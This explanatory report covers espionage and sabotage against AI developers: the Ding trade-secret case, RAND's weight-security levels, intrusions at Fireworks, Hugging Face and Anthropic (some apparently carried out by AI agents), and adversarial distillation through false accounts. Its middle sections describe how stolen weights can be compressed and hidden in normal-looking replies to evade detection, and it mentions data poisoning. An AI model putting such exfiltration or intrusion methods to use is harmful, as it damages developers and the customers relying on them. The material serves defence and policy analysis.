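# Espionage and sabotage against AI developers: how companies and governments share information about attackers

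## What do attackers want from AI developers, and what is threat information?

Espionage against AI developers means taking their models, research or capabilities without their consent. Sabotage means deliberately corrupting what they build. One defence against both is threat information sharing, in which a company or government agency that has seen an attack tells others what it looked like so that they can recognise it.

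At a June 2026 hearing of a US House committee on China, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human agents, academic partnerships and commercial investment, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026). Magnier's *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026) reports that others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. A month later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Such testimony reflects the judgement of former officials and is not proof of any particular theft.

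*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important, followed by better sharing of threat information and incident reports. Some of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The paper's disclosure lists several recommendations that could bring Irregular business, but information sharing is not among them.

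### The four targets

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called model weights, which a developer produces by running training software on very large amounts of data. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The training pipeline is the data, code, software packages, contractors and computers that the developer uses to make the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

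Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. They can run it without paying the developer or needing an account that the developer could close, and they can train it further to remove its refusals. They can also search it for weaknesses for as long as they like and use what they find against the original. The developer still has its own copy, but it has lost exclusive use of the model and can't control or recover the stolen copy. That copy becomes outdated when the developer releases a better model.

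Research secrets last longer. They include code, chip designs and training recipes, meaning the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the many settings that a company finds by expensive trial and error. In the best-known case, the US government said that Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Google was counting on some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The documents weren't enough to run a chatbot, but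 a rival with engineers and money could use them to build a comparable system sooner, and Google could lose its lead.

An attacker can also try to copy a model's capabilities without breaking into anything, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it is common and often legitimate. It is called adversarial distillation when someone does it at scale against the owner's terms, usually through disguised accounts. The attacker gets an imitation of the model's behaviour and saves part of the cost of the original research. The developer keeps its weights and recipes but loses some of the return on them. Lawmakers at the June hearing referred to reports that the Chinese company Alibaba had done this to the US developer Anthropic. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that went much further, finding that much of China's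 apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Whether adversarial distillation counts as theft is disputed.

Some attackers want to control what a model learns, which they can do without stealing anything. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants examples in the training data to teach the model a behaviour they have chosen. This gives the attacker some control over a product that other people will install and rely on. The developer may not know that its model is no longer trustworthy, and much of the harm may fall on customers.

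### The attackers

A threat actor is a person, group, company or state that plans or carries out an attack. The standard US guidance, *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), describes threat actors ranging from individuals acting alone to well-funded groups working for a criminal enterprise or a state.

Intelligence services are the most patient attackers and have the widest choice of methods. They can hack a company, recruit one of its staff or approach its academic partners, and they don't need to make a profit. State-linked firms have commercial aims but also depend on a government for money, orders or permission. Ordinary commercial rivals want to catch up or save on research. Criminals want something they can sell or hold to ransom.

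An insider is an employee, contractor or other person with authorised access who misuses it. Insiders may act for themselves or for any of the other attackers. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) mentioned both Ding and an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in the company's offices.

One person can fit several of these descriptions. Prosecutors said that Ding, while employed at Google, received emails indicating that he would become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and that he then founded another company. Ding's company wrote in an internal memo that it was marketing its services to public universities and city governments in China, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). A US court spent well over a year on roughly the question of whether Ding was an insider, a commercial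 rival or an agent of a state.

### Economic espionage, trade secret theft and competition

Two sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* cover the theft of trade secrets. Section 1832 punishes people who take a company's secret for the profit of anyone other than its owner. Section 1831, on economic espionage, punishes people who take one intending or knowing that a foreign state will benefit. Both sections also cover knowingly buying or receiving a stolen secret, as well as attempts and conspiracies.

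| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Injury to the owner | Not an element | The thief must intend it or know of it |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years in prison and $5 million | 10 years in prison and $250,000 |
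| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

Under the U.S. Code, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Model weights seem to meet both conditions while they are kept on well-guarded servers, but they meet neither once the developer has put them online for anyone to download.

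Section 1831 covers foreign instrumentalities as well as foreign governments. A company can be a "foreign instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. So whether a sale to a Chinese firm comes under the section depends on the government's role in the firm.

Ding's case tested how much a prosecutor must show under section 1831. Ding first argued that the section could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in 2025. He wrote that the text contains no such requirement and that the benefit to the foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical. The thief also does not need to have handed over the secrets. But the judge already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the Chinese state rather than help himself through an opportunity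 the state provided.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven under each section. The Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that the thefts were for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. At a hearing in June, the judge returned to the timing. Ding uploaded the files between spring 2022 and spring 2023, but the government's evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following September and October. The judge found it "very hard" to infer his earlier intention from his later conduct. Prosecutors replied that his plan dated from May 2022.

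In August the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the seven for theft stand. In the order, the judge called it a rare trial in which the government had won a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element of the crime (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). That element, listed first in the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for juries in the western United States, is that the defendant intended or knew that the actions would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent (*23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*). For theft, Ding received a sentence of one year less a day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

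The law requires less proof than some accounts of the ruling suggest. To convict Ding of espionage, prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended or knew when taking the files, and they failed to do so. They did not have to prove that Ding was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes their failure to the lack of such proof.

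Political spying aims to learn what a government or its opponents think and plan. A foreign intelligence service might target an AI developer for this purpose, reading executives' mail to learn what they have told the White House and taking nothing that a competitor would pay for. That could break other laws, but it would not be trade secret theft.

The statute leaves a lot of room for lawful competition. Its definition of "improper means" covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. It excludes reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it) and independent derivation. A company may read its rivals' papers, buy their products and hire their engineers. A court order in a civil trade secret case cannot stop a person from taking a new job, and any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse,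 not just on what the person knows. Distillation through false accounts is hard to classify because one can describe it as reverse engineering or as misrepresentation.

### Indicators, tactics and attribution

A company under attack first needs to know what to look for, and can usually put off these legal questions. Johnson and colleagues define threat information as any information related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or detect what an actor is doing. It includes security alerts, written intelligence reports and recommended settings for security tools, but most discussions are about two other kinds, indicators and tactics.

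An indicator is an observable trace that suggests an attack is coming, under way or already over. One example is the fingerprint of a malicious file, a short string computed from the file's contents. Another company can search its own machines for the fingerprint within minutes, but an attacker can change the fingerprint by slightly altering the file.

Tactics are an attacker's habitual methods. (Specialists separate tactics, techniques and procedures, in increasing order of detail, but "tactics" here covers all three.) For example, a group might always begin by sending engineers a fake job offer with an infected attachment. That habit is harder to search for automatically than a file fingerprint, but it is also harder for the group to change, because the group has to develop and practise a new method.

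Attacks on the four targets leave different traces. Copying weights may show up as an unusually large transfer out of a data centre, and an insider's theft of documents as odd behaviour by one account. Distillation can appear as hundreds of customers asking suspiciously similar things. A poisoned data set may leave no trace in the network logs. The 2016 guidance was written for conventional hacking, and it defines a threat as something that acts through an information system by means such as unauthorised access, disclosure or modification. That definition doesn't clearly cover a person who pays for an account and then breaks the terms of service.

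Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an attack, and it should come with a stated degree of confidence. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. Suppose an attack on a developer comes from a rented server in the Netherlands. Investigators may identify the server within a day, find the person who rented it months later, and never establish whether that person worked for a ministry. Attackers are seldom caught in the act, so investigators use indicators to reconstruct what happened and then compare the tactics with those of known groups. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* discusses this from the governmental side, and Kuehn (2023) from the investigative side.

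 In Ding's case everyone knew who had copied the files, and only the question of whom the theft was meant to serve remained open.

### The four directions in which warnings travel

An attacker whose method works on one developer is likely to try it on another, often with the same tools. If the first victim shares what it saw, the second can block the attack before it starts. This allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", as the security executive Tony Sager put it in a phrase quoted by Johnson and colleagues.

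Firms can warn each other about attackers. In many industries they do this through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which serves the firms in one sector. Several large US AI developers use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Firms in the same sector compete with each other, but sharing among them is especially useful because they tend to hold the same kinds of systems and information, and so face attackers with similar tactics.

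Companies can pass threat information to the government. Google detected the copying in Ding's case and reported it, according to The Next Web. A company can investigate only its own systems and staff, but the authorities can search a home, question a suspect or compare the report with others.

Governments can warn companies in turn. An intelligence service may learn of a planned attack from an intercepted message, long before the target could see anything on its own network. The White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But much of what an agency knows is classified, and many employees of AI companies are foreign citizens who cannot get a US security clearance.

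Finally, a government can warn the public or its allies, such as by publishing an attacker's tactics or naming the state it holds responsible. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that states increasingly coordinate such announcements, but that only some mention evidence and few give a level of confidence. A security team can learn from an announcement whom a government blames without learning what to search for on its own machines.

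## Have model weights or laboratory secrets been stolen, and how could they be?

Employees and intruders have taken secrets from AI developers, and a jury has convicted one former employee. It is less clear whether anyone has stolen a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nothing made public since then shows that anyone has taken the finished weights of a frontier model. But in November 2026, a company that hosts models for others disclosed something close to such a theft.

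### What intruders have reached so far

Fireworks AI runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor. In early October 2026, intruders used Fireworks' own internal credentials to get into some customers' accounts. On 9 November the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Secrets" here means the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to each other. In a second intrusion later in October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program there, which exposed more customer data (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026).

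Fireworks linked the early October breach to a criminal group that works for money. The Chinese reporter 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, writes that the attackers wanted access tokens, which they could resell to people who would then run models at the victims' expense. 杨 also lists a few customers' unfinished weights among the data the attackers reached. These were probably adaptations of models that anyone can download, and the published accounts don't establish that the weights left the machines. Still, the attackers reached model weights even though they seem to have been after something else, so the December 2025 finding now holds only for complete models.

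In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model by the French developer Mistral appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark. Mistral had given the customer the weights, so the leak did not require a break-in.

Intruders have reached internal messages, email, datasets and credentials at AI companies. *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024) reported that someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration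 of Microsoft's email. Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish open models, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of AI agents broke into its internal datasets and credentials, running the intrusion from start to finish.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading model, but poor evidence that states have not. Criminals would want to sell or run the model, and somebody would probably notice. An intelligence service has no reason to publish what it took, and because copying weights leaves the original in place, the victim may not know. A victim that does know may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a breach in 2023.

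### The routes, and RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how weights could be stolen draws on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to reach the weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code, using a stolen login, or defeating the system that controls access to files. Others need no hacking, such as walking into a building, tampering with equipment or software before the developer buys it, or bribing or threatening an employee. A few apply only to AI models.

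A developer has to defend against everything on the list, because even excellent passwords won't stop a bribed engineer. Nevo and colleagues therefore graded a developer's defences as a whole, by the strongest attacker those defences could be expected to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | What that attacker can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
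| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

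Each step multiplies the attacker's budget by at least ten, and the last by a hundred. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. SL3 is much more ordinary. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND's description of SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, a US standard that many defence contractors already have to meet. SL4 includes the standards for high-impact government systems.

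Developers have made security commitments that roughly fit this scale, but they have published little that would let an outsider judge which level they meet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some commit to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, the kinds of attackers SL3 covers, while others have made no public commitment. The report concludes that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. When Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it said that it had more than 100 security controls. The standard does not cover the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company.

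Some developers' security promises are conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that will adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The measures should then stop non-state thieves and "eventually" states. The reviewers gave the framework no credit for measurable containment thresholds because it has none. The condition could also be met too late, since a thief who takes the weights a month before the developer discovers a dangerous ability still gets that ability and can train the model further.

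A company's commitment to a security level also doesn't show that it has reached that level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties assess the security of leading developers, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked assessment and auditing protocols seventh in importance among their priorities. (Irregular could earn money from such audits.) Until someone publishes the results of such audits, any claim that a company "is at SL3" is mostly guesswork.

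### Weights on rented machines

A model is easier to guard during training than after release. During training, its weights change constantly and stay on a few clusters that the developer manages closely. After release, copies of the finished model sit for weeks or months in the memory of processors in many data centres, which often belong to somebody else. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) examines the case where the developer controls the software that answers customers' questions, but a cloud company owns the machines, cables and switches and rents neighbouring machines to other people. An attacker would not need to break into the developer's software, and might instead work from a neighbouring machine or another processor on the same internal network, or have physical access to the hardware.

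The usual defence against weight theft is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data as it moves between chips and blocks unauthorised programs from reading it. Jain and colleagues point out that it leaves the weights unencrypted inside the processor's memory and relies on access rules to protect them there. It also slows responses by about 10 to 20 percent, and they say that most models run without it. They propose scattering the weights around the memory in a shuffled order, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They describe the goal as making theft harder, and concede that the method fails against anyone who takes over the machine's operating system.

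Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. A more ambitious measure, a tamper-resistant hardware module built specifically to hold weights, ranked eighth. If such a module worked, an attacker who controlled the server could use the model but not copy it.

### How long it takes to move a model

The size of model weights gives them some natural protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 2 terabytes. Transferring it at 10 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections, takes about 18.5 days. If the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size, the transfer takes about 28 hours.

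An 18-day transfer gives a security team weekends, shift changes and routine checks in which to notice an unexplained flow of data, while a 28-hour transfer may give it only one night. The model's size helps defenders only if the transfer speed is limited. On an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, copying the uncompressed model would take 27 minutes.

Limiting the speed of outgoing data can protect model weights, but it does not protect research secrets, because documents are much smaller. Linwei Ding took 1,255 files from Google. If each had been a megabyte, sending them all out at 10 megabits per second would have taken about 17 minutes.

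### Can a thief really compress a model sixteenfold?

The factor of sixteen comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers already compress models, usually by a factor of two to four, to run them more cheaply, and the compressed model has to work as it is. A thief can compress the weights much further before stealing them, because they can repair the damage later on their own computers.

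The method works roughly like rounding. Brown and colleagues cut the weights into short groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a small shared list, so they only had to store the match's position on the list. They then applied the same procedure to the remaining errors, up to four times. To restore the model, they rebuilt the weights from the list and trained the result briefly on ordinary text.

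Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The original model scored 56.5 percent. After compression from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, the restored model scored 54.9. A model compressed to the same size with an existing method that keeps models ready to run scored 23.5, no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues also gave the same repair training to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6, so the restored model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file rather than come from the repair. The repair training used a billion tokens (fragments of words), around 0.01 percent of what the original training had needed.

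That is an impressive result for a very small model, but a bit less than the paper's summary suggests. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a reduction of about 14 times, and the restored model was also noticeably worse at predicting text. The larger model tested, with 7 billion parameters, did worse, and its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.52 bits per parameter. It received only a twentieth of the repair training, which may explain the drop, but the experiment can't confirm that.

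Brown and colleagues nevertheless think that bigger models may be easier to compress, possibly by a factor of 160. Their evidence is a model with 70 billion parameters whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. However, they lacked the resources to evaluate it fully, and small numerical errors in the weights can add up to a broken model. Nobody has publicly demonstrated sixteenfold compression of a frontier model, but it is reasonable for defenders to plan for it.

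### The odds of getting away with it

The paper also has a simple model of a theft. The attacker has already got into a server that answers customers, and can read the weights. They are not on the premises and can't carry out a drive. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the model inside normal-looking replies to accounts that they control. The time this takes is

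days = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing on any one day, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p) raised to the number of days.

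Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 fake accounts (0.2 percent of 100 million daily users), a tenth of each reply available for hidden data, compression of 32 times and a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day. Putting those numbers into the formula gives these results:

| What an average user receives per day | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time, compressed 32 times | Chance of success |
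|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

The reduction "from months to days" in the paper's summary matches the row with one image. In that row, compression barely changes the outcome because the thief would probably have succeeded anyway. At the assumed 0.1 percent daily chance of detection, the developer would take nearly three years, on average, to notice. If the daily chance were 5 percent, the uncompressed theft would succeed 0.2 percent of the time and the compressed one 83 percent. Compression therefore helps the thief most when the developer would probably detect a theft that lasts months but not one that lasts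 days.

The assumptions favor the attacker in other ways too. Running 200,000 fake accounts that all behave like customers is a large operation. Brown and colleagues admit that their formula leaves out the extra risk of detection when the attacker does more, as well as the computing work needed to compress a huge model on the owner's servers, which the owner might notice. The table is better for ranking services by exposure than for predicting a real theft. For example, stolen weights are much easier to hide in the output of a service that sends video than in that of one that sends text.

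### Limits on outgoing data, and other defences

Developers can slow the theft of model weights by capping how much data a server may send. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early controls of this kind, aiming to use the large size of the weights to its advantage. To make the theft of the 2-terabyte model last a year, a developer would have to limit the thief to about 500 kilobits per second. If the thief can compress the weights sixteenfold, the limit has to fall to about 32 kilobits per second, so a cap based on the original file size would be sixteen times too high.

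A single cap on data leaving the whole service can't be tight enough to stop a theft, because it must let customers' answers through. Using Brown and colleagues' numbers, 100 million users who each read ten pages a day receive about 3 terabytes of text daily, nearly the size of the 3.6-terabyte model in their hypothetical example.

Capping each server's outgoing traffic works better. If the company spreads those users evenly over 1,000 servers, each server needs only about 280 kilobits per second. A thief who controlled one server and all of its traffic would need 75 days to send out a copy of the model compressed sixteenfold. Brown and colleagues also suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that turn its output into pictures and speech. The language model's server then sends out only text, and the high-volume traffic comes from machines that don't hold the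 language model's weights.

Researchers also tried changing the weights themselves to make theft harder. Extra training that made the weights harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 percent. The researchers also considered altering the weights at intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief can largely undo this mathematically for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model that way turned out to be much harder.

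The third change was a watermark. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of the model, giving the time and the data centre or server the copy came from. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after further training on about a million tokens. They did not test it against someone who was trying to remove it. A developer could use a watermark to find out which site had leaked, and it could help other companies recognise a stolen model if they were asked to host it, but it doesn't prevent theft. Mistral's leaked model shows that developers were already marking copies in 2024.

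All this arithmetic assumes that the weights leave over a network. An employee with a drive in a pocket can ignore it.

### Employees, applicants and a hidden recorder

The best-documented theft was by a Google employee, Ding, who uploaded company documents to his personal Google cloud account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that he downloaded them to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. Prosecutors said he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

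Ding's lawyers did not deny that he copied the files. In closing arguments they said that he had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them, and that they weren't trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury rejected these arguments. Judge Chhabria later called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling on the espionage charges, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

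That description matters when people cite the case as an example of Chinese espionage. It also suggests that Google's defences were weak at the time, because a disorganised thief kept uploading files for about eleven months.

Ding received a prison sentence of just under a year, two years of supervised release and a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

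In October 2026, two months after the espionage acquittal, the State Department used a 2023 law on significant thefts of trade secrets to sanction five Chinese entities connected with Ding. According to China Money Network, they are Ding's own company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's investment vehicles. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions are an official accusation rather than a court finding, because the government did not have to prove to a jury that any of the five knew what Ding was doing.

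In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in a federal court in California. The case involves no foreign government. The complaint alleges that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and then copied confidential files about xAI's Grok models. It also alleges that he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. The next month the judge issued a temporary restraining order to prevent harm while the case continued, without deciding whether Li had stolen anything.

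On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng. If the accusation is true, the target was executives' conversations, which could reveal research plans, security arrangements or what the company was telling the government. Software that guards the weights would not detect such a recording.

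Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, wrote in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining since April 2024. Such applications were rising by 27 percent a quarter, and the applicants increasingly sought jobs in AI and machine learning. Schmidt said they did it for money, typically working remotely under a false identity and sending their wages home to fund the regime's weapons programmes. The figure is Amazon's own count of suspected cases, and it doesn't show that any applicant was after AI secrets. But an operative hired to earn a salary would have the same access as any other employee, and could be told to use it to steal secrets.

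### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and that they had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but called it limited. It said the researchers had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports both accounts.

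Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding and reporting flaws within set limits. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. Both have a commercial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells a product that customers have to trust.

Even by Anthropic's account, outsiders got in through a supplier, as the criminals did in the second Fireworks intrusion. The systems that hold the weights were apparently separate, which is what a developer most needs. By Cathedral's account, the agents also reached material that would help an intelligence service recruit an employee, such as what people earn and what they complain about to colleagues.

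Company employees found most of the thefts and intrusions described here. Google noticed Ding's copying, and Fireworks and Hugging Face discovered their own intruders. This fits former officials' complaint to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026, reported by DiMolfetta, that US agencies have not kept pace. It doesn't prove them right, because an agency that stopped a theft might keep quiet to protect its sources. But a developer can see only what happens on its own systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists developers' lack of access to classified threat intelligence as an obstacle to better security.

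## Is copying a model through its public interface a form of theft?

A rival can train a model on the answers a developer's model gives to customers, even if the developer guards its weights perfectly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each complained about this in February 2026, and in September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. There is good evidence that people used thousands of false accounts to collect answers, but how much the companies gained is far less certain. Whether they stole anything depends more on the false accounts than on the copying, because developers copy models this way every day with permission.

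### How one model learns from another

Distillation needs a strong model, called the teacher, and a weaker one, called the student. Suppose a company wants its student to get better at programming. It prepares a large set of problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It usually does this through the teacher's API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model.

The company then trains the student on the pairs of problems and replies. At each point in a reply, the student estimates how likely every possible next token is, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual choice more likely. In its simplest form, training reduces this number:

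loss = −(1 ÷ T) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply, and p(1), p(2) and so on are the probabilities the student gave to each of the teacher's tokens, given the problem and the reply so far. If the student gives each of these tokens a probability of 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3, and at 80 percent it is about 0.22. Finally, the company tests the student on new problems and collects more replies wherever the student still does badly.

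According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, companies also use a teacher to write practice problems, clean errors and duplicates out of training data, and grade the student. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem and gets a reward if it succeeds. Simple software can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a strong model to judge whether the student has converted a large program to another programming language without breaking it.

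The teacher model's reasoning is often the most valuable thing to collect. Current models work through a hard problem step by step before answering, and a model trained on those steps learns the method as well as the answer. Many US developers therefore hide the steps. Google usually gives customers a summary, and Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted form.

Distillation transfers the teacher's behaviour on problems like those the copying company chose, but not its weights or training recipe, so the company still needs a base model, chips and engineers. Anthropic warned in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. For example, a training set of 100,000 answers about code contains few examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon.

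Developers distil their own models mainly to make smaller versions that cost less to run, as the image company Black Forest Labs did. OpenAI and Google offer customers tools for distillation, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used it in building its open model Olmo 3. Owners can distil a model more efficiently than outsiders because they can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, while an API customer usually gets little more than the text.

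### Accounts, resellers and proxies

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants Claude's answers has to hide its location. It can buy access from a "transfer station", a reseller that passes requests through servers elsewhere, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. These resellers advertise on Chinese shopping sites, and CNAS found that the leading seller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 sales. CloseAI, a large transfer station, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses.

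Transfer stations also serve programmers and researchers who just want help with their work, so a request that arrives through one is weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the operators replaced it.

Lawful intermediaries can hide a campaign too. Routing services such as OpenRouter send requests to many developers' models under their own credentials. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud and promises customers not to share their inputs with the developer. If a company splits its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each sees only some of them.

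A reseller can supply a false name, a working payment card and an innocent-looking network address, but it can't hide the prompt, because the model has to process it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request isn't suspicious, but if tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably building a training set.

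The accounts may also share payment methods, send requests at the same times, or all switch to a new model on the day it comes out. The number of exchanges per account is less revealing, because the campaigns Anthropic disclosed averaged about 670, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

### What the developers saw, and what they inferred

Anthropic published the most detailed company report on 23 February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

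| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Main grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
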